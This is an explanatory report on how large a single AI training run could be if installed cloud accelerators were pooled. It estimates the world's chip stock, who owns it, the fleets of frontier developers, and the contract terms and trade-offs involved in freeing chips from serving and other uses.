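# Pooling installed cloud AI chips for a single large training run, and how large a run they allow

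## What a training run needs and why existing chips could supply it

Pooling installed AI chips means assigning processors that already serve separate users or purposes in data centres to one training run, the continuous computation that produces a single AI model. The largest runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, often for months. A developer that wants a larger run can wait for factories to make more chips or take over more of those that cloud companies have already installed. Taking over installed chips is quicker, but they belong to many owners, are spread across many buildings and are mostly in use for other work.

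### What happens in a training run

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets their values in many small steps. Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the chips take a batch of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and compute the model's prediction of each next token. The training software then compares the predictions with the real text and runs a backward pass through the model to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. It shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the next step begins with new text.

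Training is almost entirely multiplication and addition, so the size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For each token, the forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four. Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI models and hardware, and its guide *Estimation* gives the total for training a language model as about 6 × parameters × tokens. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. A model with 500 billion active parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens needs 6 × 5e11 × 1e14 = 3e26 FLOP, where 3e26 means 3 followed by 26 zeros.

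Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, do so in two stages. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), describes these as pretraining, which produces a raw model that predicts text, and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Both stages count towards the size of a run.

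### What an accelerator does

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. It performs far more multiplications and additions in parallel than an ordinary processor. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series as prominent examples. An accelerator's speed is the number of floating-point operations it performs per second (FLOP/s).

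AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Nvidia lists its peak speed for 16-bit numbers as 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s), but the chip can reach that only when it can skip half the entries of a matrix because they are zero. On ordinary matrices the peak is 989 teraFLOP/s, or about 1e15 FLOP/s.

Accelerators differ so much in speed that analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak FLOP/s. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e in Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership. Epoch AI compares chips at 8-bit precision, but for most chips the ratio to an H100 is about the same at 16 bits, because halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed. For chips without an 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed, which makes the count rougher.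 H100e measures only arithmetic speed, so two fleets of a million H100e each can differ widely in memory, age and the network between their chips.

### Why training takes many chips and serving takes few

A single H100 working at 35% of its peak would need about 27,000 years to perform 3e26 FLOP. It would also run out of memory, because it holds 80 gigabytes and a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Training needs several times that for the working data it keeps alongside each parameter.

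Developers therefore split each copy of the model across a group of chips and set up many such groups, each processing its own part of the batch. In synchronous training, the standard method, the groups combine their results after every step so that all copies receive the same adjustment. The next step cannot begin until the slowest chip has finished. All the chips must be free at the same time and connected by fast links.

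Serving a model, also called inference, means using a trained model to answer users' requests. Requests are independent of one another, so the operator needs only enough chips to hold one copy of the model, and adds copies as demand grows. A comment under the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* gives the memory of one rack of Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 chips as 14 or 20 terabytes, respectively. Such a rack contains 72 chips and can hold a model of several trillion parameters. A popular chatbot can therefore run on thousands of small, separate installations without fast links between them.

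Serving also strains a chip differently from training. To generate each token of an answer, the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, and in the time it takes to read one byte it could perform about 300 FLOP. Generating a token for a single user takes only about one FLOP per byte read at 16-bit precision. Operators narrow this gap by processing many users' requests together, but Epoch AI notes that memory bandwidth is still often the bottleneck. In training, the chips apply each parameter to thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic matters much more.

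Despite these differences, the same chip can often handle both training and serving. Nvidia sells the H100 for both. Chips that a cloud company bought to answer chatbot requests could in principle join a training run, if someone can free enough of them at once and connect them well enough.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

In a cloud rental, one company owns the accelerators and another pays to use them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity used by OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers, and OpenAI reportedly rents most of its share on long-term contracts, so it keeps the same chips for several years. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) describes what the two developers buy as reserved GPU capacity, network bandwidth and storage. OpenAI rents mainly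 from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, while Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google.

Google and Meta own large fleets of accelerators and run their frontier laboratories in-house, but those laboratories have to share the fleets with other uses. Both companies use accelerators to choose the advertisements and posts that people see, and Google rents out part of its fleet to outside customers, including Anthropic.

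Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models from their own data centres, and Epoch AI points out that the developer may lack the operational control to move that capacity to research. Anyone who wants to pool chips needs the consent of the company that controls them, which may not be the company that owns or uses them.

### How to calculate the size of a run

Four quantities determine how large a run is:

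**run size in FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds**

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues gave this formula as one of two ways to estimate the computation used to train a model. The other is to count the operations from the model's design and data. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak FLOP/s that the run turns into useful model arithmetic. A chip can be busy all day at 35% utilisation, because it spends part of each step fetching data from memory or exchanging results with other chips. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs.

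Take 100,000 H100s that run for 100 days at 35% utilisation:

- 100 days × 86,400 seconds per day = 8.64e6 seconds
- 100,000 chips × 1e15 FLOP/s = 1e20 FLOP/s at peak
- 1e20 FLOP/s × 0.35 = 3.5e19 FLOP/s of useful arithmetic
- 3.5e19 FLOP/s × 8.64e6 seconds = 3.02e26 FLOP, or roughly 3e26

At 30% utilisation the same chips would yield 2.6e26 FLOP, and at 50% they would yield 4.3e26. If the developer could do all the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, the chips' peak speed would double, and so would the size of the run at the same utilisation. People usually count training FLOP without adjusting for precision.

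Epoch AI applies the same formula to ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model whose training took the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for about 2,500 days, and gets 8.1e21 FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 30%. The run of 3e26 FLOP is about 37,000 times as large, which is big but not extraordinary by 2026 standards. According to the LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 1e26 FLOP, including both pretraining and reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. On the assumptions above, 33,000 H100s could complete a run of 1e26 FLOP in 100 days.

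### The stock and the share

The number of chips in a run is itself a product of two quantities:

**number of chips = world's stock × share given to the run**

Because the stock is measured in H100e, peak speed is fixed at 1e15 FLOP/s per H100e, and faster new chips count as a larger stock. If utilisation and duration stay the same, a run can grow only through a larger stock or a larger share of it.

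100,000 H100s are half of one percent of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at that time. The rest probably went to smaller developers and to uses such as recommender systems, openly available models, and software for images, biology or robotics.

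A training run competes for chips with the developer's other work. OpenAI divided its capacity in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). An earlier Epoch AI estimate found that most of OpenAI's research capacity in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer could therefore make its largest run considerably larger by reassigning chips it already uses, before renting more.

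A developer's share can rise within months, because it takes a contract or a management decision rather than a new factory. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that Elon Musk's xAI had built for itself, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that the chips already installed in Colossus 1 amount to about 300,000 H100e, a quarter of the 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic used at the end of 2025. The deal shows how quickly a large block of chips can move from one developer to another, but not that Anthropic could put all of its capacity into one run, since its chips are of several makes and are spread across several states.

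A single run's share of the stock cannot exceed 100%, however. The stock itself can keep growing, but only as fast as factories make chips and data centres install them, and installation takes weeks or months after delivery. Production has grown fast, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter increasing about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

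### Two ways to make more chips

People who say that AI will need "new fabrication" can mean either more output from existing factories or new factories, which have very different timetables. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, using silicon discs called wafers in plants called fabs.

Existing fabs add to the stock of chips every month, and TSMC can also increase their output. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chairman, C.C. Wei, said the company is converting tools from its older 5-nanometre process to the newer 3-nanometre one, raising the productivity of its fabs to produce more wafers, and shifting work between processes where it has room. These measures can take effect without a new building, but a tool converted to 3-nanometre work no longer makes 5-nanometre chips. More wafers also do not help unless the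 supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside each accelerator, grows with them. Epoch AI judged that memory to be perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025.

Wei told analysts that building a fab takes two to three years and ramping up to full output takes another one to two, so a fab that TSMC decides on today would reach full output in three to five years. The new 3-nanometre capacity that arrives sooner comes from projects already under way. TSMC scheduled volume production for the first half of 2027 at a fab in Tainan, for the second half of 2027 at one in Arizona whose construction is complete, and for 2028 at one in Japan. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei announced a further 100 billion dollars for Arizona, probably enough for four or more additional fabs, and said their schedule would depend on the market.

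For the next few years, existing fabs and those now under construction will largely determine how fast the stock of AI chips can grow. A developer that wants its largest run to grow faster than the stock has to use a larger share of the installed chips. How far that share can rise depends first on how many chips are installed and who holds them.

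## How many AI chips are installed and who holds them

Chipmakers seldom publish how many AI chips they sell, and cloud companies seldom publish how many they own. Most public knowledge of the stock comes from Epoch AI's estimates. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running in data centres. The five frontier developers with the most computing power together used about 6 million.

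### Chips sold

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue to estimate how many there are, as described in the *Methodology* for its sales data. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, and the total was 102.3 billion dollars in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI divides the reported revenue among chip models based on Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each model's revenue by an average price from press reports and analysts. For 2025, it assumes a price of 22,000 to 30,000 dollars for a Hopper-generation chip (the H100 and the H200) and 33,000 to 42,000 dollars for a GB200, the usual form of the B200 chip from the newer Blackwell generation.

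Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two differences partly cancel out when the chips are converted to H100 equivalents (H100e), leaving the model's total about 7% below the total implied by Huang's figures.

Other makers disclose less. Google designs its TPUs but buys them from the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs by dividing what it thinks Google pays Broadcom by a price per chip based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Epoch AI relies mainly on a figure from Amazon for Trainium2, and on outside analysts for Huawei's chips.

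Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals, and in most of them the top is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least about Amazon. It has made large revisions to its estimates for individual makers. According to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI raised its estimate of the TPUs' computing power by 36% in January 2026, and in March it cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. In April it removed about 1 million H100e, or 5% of the total, from its ownership data because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from those of unnamed owners.

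The count starts in 2022 for Nvidia and later for other makers. It does not subtract retired chips, which probably matters little because recent sales are much larger than old ones. It also excludes the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, but both companies make far fewer of these than Google or Amazon make of theirs.

Sales have continued to grow since then. In the last quarter of 2025, makers shipped about 4.5 million H100e, including 2.96 million from Nvidia and 976,000 from Google, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. If quarterly sales have kept growing 2.5-fold per year, makers sold roughly another 22 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the cumulative total to about 42 million. TPU shipments fit this trend. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 800,000 TPUs (2 million H100e) in the third quarter of 2026, which is 22% of what the trend implies for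 all makers and about the same as Google's share in late 2025. Epoch AI has seen some signs of slower growth, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

### From sale to operation

A chip counts as sold when its maker records the revenue, normally on delivery. The maker often delivers chips to a company that assembles them into servers and ships the servers to a data centre for installation. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months after delivery to start earning money from its hardware. By the end of the year it had cut this to weeks.

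Sales are growing so fast that even a short delay between sale and operation means a large share of the chips sold are not yet running. More than a fifth of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was sold in the last three months of that year. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million H100e were operational at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. Applying the same delays to the extrapolated total for September 2026 would give about 33 million and 26 million.

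Epoch AI has little direct evidence on typical installation delays, so its models allow for anything from half a quarter to two quarters. Technical problems can delay a whole generation of chips. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations for months. Limited electricity may also delay installation. Epoch AI's sales data covered a total of over 15 million H100e at launch in January 2026. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the power draw of the chips alone at over 10 gigawatts (GW), around twice the average consumption of New York City. Servers, cooling and other equipment roughly double that.

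Applying a single average delay to all chips can also understate the operational stock. If a third of chips go into operation immediately and the rest sit in storage for a year, the operational chips include some from the latest and largest shipments, which a uniform delay would leave out. But long waits cannot persist across the industry, because buyers would eventually stop ordering chips they could not install.

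### Who owns the chips

The five largest hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. The table shows who owned the 20 million H100e sold by then. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle combined, and for all other owners, were calculated by subtraction.

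| Owner | Million H100e | Main chips |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | TPUs (3.7), Nvidia (1.2) |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | 6.9 | mostly Nvidia, plus Amazon's Trainium |
| Meta | 2.3 | Nvidia (1.8), AMD (0.5) |
| Chinese companies | just over 1 | Huawei, Nvidia |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | Nvidia |
| SpaceX | 0.55 | Nvidia |
| All others | about 3.3 | mostly Nvidia |

Epoch AI attributes all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia does not list its customers' purchases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for ownership starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. It then splits that half using analysts' estimates, which put Microsoft's share of the revenue in 2024 at 21% and Meta's at about 11%.

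Epoch AI checks these shares against each company's capital spending. It raised its estimate of Meta's share from 11% to about 13% for 2025, because at 11% Nvidia's chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's budget while Meta was building more AI data centres. It also assumes that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less than smaller buyers and therefore get 3 to 6% more chips per dollar than the average price implies.

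CoreWeave's total is more precise, with a 90% interval of 811,000 to 866,000 H100e. The company reports its power capacity every quarter and has disclosed how many chips it ran at the end of 2023 and 2024. Its total includes about 70,000 H100e of chips it had bought but not yet put into use.

The remaining owners are mostly Nvidia customers, and smaller cloud companies may hold most of their chips. Many of these companies take part in national projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which provided 15% of its data centre revenue in 2025. Tesla reported 120,000 H100e for training its driving software.

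The Chinese total in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) excludes chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI later estimated these at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e for 2024 and 2025 combined. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records and domestic production data to trace where chips end up, regardless of who owns them. It found that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

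A chip's owner does not always have sole control of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors share ownership of some of SpaceX's data centres, and that Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers.

### What the five leading developers use

The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates, in millions of H100e, of the computing power the five developers have for research, training and serving users. The estimates include both owned and rented chips. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX bought in 2026, and Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's AI division.

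| Developer | December 2024 | December 2025 | 90% interval, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Total | 1.47 | 6.13 | |

Epoch AI gets its intervals by running its calculation many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges (*AI Chip Users*, 2026). Each interval contains 90% of the results.

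OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its total capacity over time. It reported capacity as electrical power, which was 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Including its share of the server and other computing equipment, an H100 draws about 1.45 kW. A GB200 draws about 2.09 kW per chip but is about 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI's 1.9 GW could therefore run about 1.3 million H100e if all its chips were H100s, or 2.3 million if all were GB200s. Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million, assuming that OpenAI bought chips in the same proportions as Nvidia's overall sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill gives 1.64 million. The power-based estimate would be too high if the 1.9 GW included cooling and other building loads, but Epoch AI considers that only 10% likely.

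Anthropic's power figure of 1.4 GW comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the gap. The evidence is firmer for the part of the total at Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, where about 700,000 Trainium2 chips (470,000 H100e) were in place for Anthropic at the end of 2025.

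The estimate for Google DeepMind depends on how Google divides its fleet. Epoch AI assumes that 69% of Google's 5 million H100e, or 3.4 million, were operational. Google has said that about half of its machine learning capacity serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research use 35% of the cloud half, mainly to serve Gemini to businesses, and 57% of the internal half. DeepMind would then use 46% of the operational fleet, or 1.58 million H100e, though Epoch AI considers anything from a third to two-thirds plausible. It assumes that Meta's AI division gets about half of Meta's 1.7 million operational H100e, plus a small amount of rented capacity.

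SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, for which SpaceX has published figures. The figure for SpaceXAI in Epoch AI's documentation is 635,000 H100e, slightly higher than the one in the table.

The five developers' 6.1 million H100e are 31% of all chips sold by the end of 2025. If the delay between sale and operation was one quarter, they are 38% of the 16 million that were operational; if it was two, they are 51% of the 12 million. The 51% is somewhat too high, because Epoch AI derives its numbers for Google DeepMind and Meta from operational fleets, which would also be smaller with a longer delay. Correcting for this gives the five about 5.6 million H100e, or 47% of the world's operational total. Errors in the individual estimates matter about as much as the delay. If these errors are largely independent, the combined total could be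 anywhere from about 5 to 7.5 million.

All five have probably grown a lot since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025. SpaceX's two Memphis sites grew from about 550,000 to 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, although SpaceX rents out part of that capacity.

### What the other chips do

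Assuming chips take one quarter to become operational, nearly 10 million operational H100e were not in use by the five developers at the end of 2025. On Epoch AI's assumptions, Google used about 700,000 of these for advertising, search, translation and other services outside DeepMind, and Meta used about 800,000 for its core business, mainly for recommender systems, which select posts and advertisements. Many of these systems now use large transformers, the type of neural network used in language models. Meta has trained some of its recommenders on thousands of GPUs, and said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business.

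Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's own service for OpenAI's models uses at most about a quarter as much capacity as OpenAI's fleet, or roughly 400,000 H100e. Chinese companies had up to about 1 million H100e.

That leaves around 7 million H100e whose use is poorly known. Much of this capacity belongs to cloud companies that rent it to many customers. Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown, but it lists smaller developers' work and running open-weight models, which anyone can download, among the likely uses. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI laboratories, whose size Epoch AI does not know.

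### Chip families and generations

Nvidia's chips made up over 13 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold by the end of 2025, and Google's TPUs made up about 3.7 million. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips came to about 0.9 million H100e. AMD, Huawei and older Amazon chips made up most of the rest.

Chips of different generations vary widely in speed. The values below come from Epoch AI's conversions, some calculated from its quarterly table of units and computing power.

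| Chip | Maker | Main period of sale | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | until 2023 | 0.32 |
| H100, H200 | Nvidia | 2023–2025 | 1 |
| H20 (for China) | Nvidia | 2024–2025 | 0.15 |
| GB200 | Nvidia | from late 2024 | 2.5 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 2023–2024 | 0.20 |
| TPU v5p | Google | 2024 | 0.46 |
| TPU v6e | Google | late 2024–2025 | 0.93 |
| TPUv7 | Google | from late 2025 | 2.3 |
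| Trainium2 | Amazon | from 2024 | 0.67 |
| MI300X | AMD | from 2024 | 1.3 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | from 2024 | 0.77 |

Older chips are numerous but contribute little computing power. Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023, equivalent to 280,000 H100e, or 1.4% of the stock at the end of 2025. Google bought about 2.3 million TPU v5e chips, equivalent to 450,000 H100e. Because the stock tripled in 2025, about two-thirds of the computing power sold by the end of that year was less than a year old. By October 2025, Nvidia had sold about 6.4 million H100e of Blackwell chips outside China and 4.3 million H100e of Hopper chips, although there were still far more Hopper chips.

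Blackwell's share has probably grown further in 2026. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July, but has since begun shipping it. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom started production shipments of the TPU 8i in the quarter it reported in September. Broadcom also began supplying OpenAI's first custom chip that quarter.

Developers have different mixes of chips. Epoch AI models OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 as almost entirely Nvidia, with about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells. Anthropic probably had about half of its power capacity in Trainium2 and the rest in Nvidia chips and TPUs. Google owns the largest stock of any one chip family, but its TPUs (3.7 million H100e) span several generations.

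### What H100-equivalents hide

The H100 and H200 each count as one H100e, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, so a fleet of H200s can hold the same model on fewer chips. In the Blackwell generation, the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200 and a similar 8-bit speed.

The speed of memory and of the links between chips strongly affects how well chips serve models. Epoch AI created an index of inference capacity that accounts for both. It found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while total peak arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold, so a count in H100e would miss more than half of the growth in capacity.

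H100e figures also don't reflect how chips are connected. Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in racks that closely link 72 of them, while a typical H100 server contains eight.

The conversion also treats 8-bit integer and floating-point arithmetic as equivalent. An H100 supports 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, while an A100 supports 8-bit arithmetic only on integers. Developers normally train in floating point, which can represent very large and very small values, so an A100 has to work at 16 bits, at half its 8-bit speed. An H100 training at 8 bits is therefore about six times as fast as an A100, rather than three times as fast, as the table implies.

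A chip's actual speed also depends on its software, which is more reliable for some chips than others. Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for training and less accurate for tasks that depend on how fast a chip can read its memory.

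## How chips already in use are freed for a training run

Nearly all installed AI chips are already in use, so a larger training run has to take chips from other work. A company can reassign chips it already controls, rent chips when another customer's contract ends, pay another user to give up chips, or reclaim chips it rented out on interruptible terms. Without a government order, the contracts between owners and users determine which of these options are possible and how quickly they can free chips.

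### What cloud contracts allow

Cloud companies rent out AI chips on terms that range from minutes to many years. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, finds that contracts of at least six months cover most of the market. Frontier developers usually reserve capacity for four or five years, in clusters that draw 50 to 100 megawatts or more. A cluster of 50 to 100 megawatts holds about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each GB300 counts as 2.5 H100e, like a GB200, a run on a million H100e would need all the chips from about 8 to 17 such contracts.

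Long reservations are normally take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the chips whether or not it uses them. The cloud company can borrow against this guaranteed income to buy the chips, which gives it a strong reason to refuse to let the customer leave early. A hyperscaler sometimes rents a cluster from a smaller cloud company and sublets it to a developer, so a third party may also have to agree to any change.

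SpaceX has published looser terms. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX's customers pay a monthly fee under contracts that typically last three years, and after an initial period either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. A 100-day training run would last ten days longer than that notice period.

Amazon sells scheduled access as Capacity Blocks. The customer reserves servers for fixed future dates and pays in advance. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025, updated October 2026) lists Amazon's price as $47.757 an hour for a server with eight H100s, or $5.97 per chip. When Amazon launched the product in 2023, a customer could reserve at most 64 servers, or 512 H100s, for up to 14 days. Amazon has since allowed longer blocks, but the product still suits short jobs much better than frontier training.

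On-demand customers make no commitment and keep their chips for as long as they pay the hourly rate. Interruptible (or "spot") customers accept that the provider can take the chips back at short notice, which is two minutes at Amazon.

### An owner reassigns its own chips

At a company that owns its chips and runs its own laboratory, senior managers decide who uses the chips. They can reassign those in internal use without outside consent, so freeing the chips can take only as long as engineers need to move or stop the existing work.

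Google can free fewer chips for a training run than the size of its fleet suggests. According to Epoch AI, Google told investors in February 2026 that just over half of its machine-learning compute that year would go to its cloud business. Multi-year contracts commit much of that half to customers. Google's agreement with Anthropic alone covers five gigawatts over five years and up to a million TPUv7 chips, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. A million of those chips would have nearly half as much computing power as Google owned at the end of 2025.

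Teams inside Google DeepMind compete for chips that Google also sells to Anthropic and Meta, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, said that Google rations chips internally by managers' seniority, while outside customers get theirs by contract. Google did not dispute the account and replied that the whole industry is short of computing power.

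Google has rented chips from a competitor, SpaceX. It agreed to pay $920 million a month until mid-2029 and could cancel if the chips arrived more than a month after 30 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) reports that the deal covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips. That works out at about $11.50 per chip-hour.

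Meta does not have Google's large cloud business, so freeing chips would mostly mean giving up advertising income and user attention. Meta attributes much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook, and of a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos, to better AI recommendations. Epoch AI thinks larger recommender systems could easily have added tens of billions of dollars to Meta's yearly revenue. Renting the roughly 800,000 H100e that Meta used for its core business at the end of 2025 would cost about $19 billion a year at the October 2026 price of $2.74 per H100-hour. Many of those chips may therefore be worth more to Meta than their rental price. Meta could still pause training new recommenders for 100 days and lose much less than if it switched off the ones that choose posts now.

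High rents can also lead an owner to rent out chips it would otherwise use for its own models. By November 2026, SpaceX made more than half its money from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, and Elon Musk had sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.

### A developer moves rented chips from serving to training

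A developer that controls its rented chips can switch them from serving to training without asking the owner. It already owes the rent, so the switch adds nothing to its cloud bill. Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to Trainium chips, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs at several cloud companies, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Such software could help free a block of chips of one type for training by moving their users to other hardware. The switch probably takes days or weeks, depending mainly on how much serving the developer has to move.

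Moving chips to training leaves a developer's users with a worse or more expensive service. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, a developer short of chips can tighten usage limits, raise prices, offer a worse product, cut research or train smaller models. Anthropic tightened its limits during peak hours in the spring of 2026 and moved towards charging by usage, as Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports. Moving more chips to training would have meant even stricter limits.

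Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the income lost when chips are taken away from serving users. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure, or $1.72 of revenue for each dollar spent. Some of that compute went to research and training, so each dollar spent on serving users must have brought in more than $1.72 on average. But a developer would start with its least profitable users, so it could free the first chips at a much smaller loss than the average suggests.

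### Renting chips as other contracts end

When a contract ends, the owner can offer the chips to a new customer. The new customer has to wait until then and outbid the current customer, who loses the capacity.

Few chips came free this way in 2026. SemiAnalysis found that most providers had no Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) coming off contract, because customers were renewing. Some customers renewed H100s at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some signed up for another four years. Half the providers it asked could not supply even 64 Hopper chips.

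Newer chips will take longer to become available. Most of the installed chips are recent, and a five-year contract signed in 2025 runs until 2030. A developer can reserve chips that a cloud company has yet to install, but by the spring of 2026 customers had already reserved all the capacity due to start by August or September.

### Buying out another user

A developer in a hurry can pay another user to give up its chips early. The user will want at least what the chips are worth to its own business. If the user is renting the chips, the owner usually has to agree too. SemiAnalysis has heard of tenants subletting parts of their clusters, but on a much smaller scale than a frontier run needs.

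The largest known case, Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 in May 2026, was simpler because the owner, SpaceX, was also the user. xAI had built the site for its own Grok models before SpaceX bought xAI. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* said the company would get over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, drawing more than 300 megawatts, within the month. Epoch AI counts these chips as about 300,000 H100e. The deal soon grew to about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX charged a reduced fee in May and June while it handed them over, so a block of that size can change hands in about two months.

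SpaceX had its own reasons to rent out Colossus 1. It had run into an ageing network, a mix of chip generations, and delays on the links to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). It was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, according to its share prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Another owner might demand much more for a site that worked well for training.

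Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). That comes to about $5.30 per GPU-hour. If the chips outside Colossus 1 are all GB200s, the price is about $3 per H100-equivalent hour, close to the market price.

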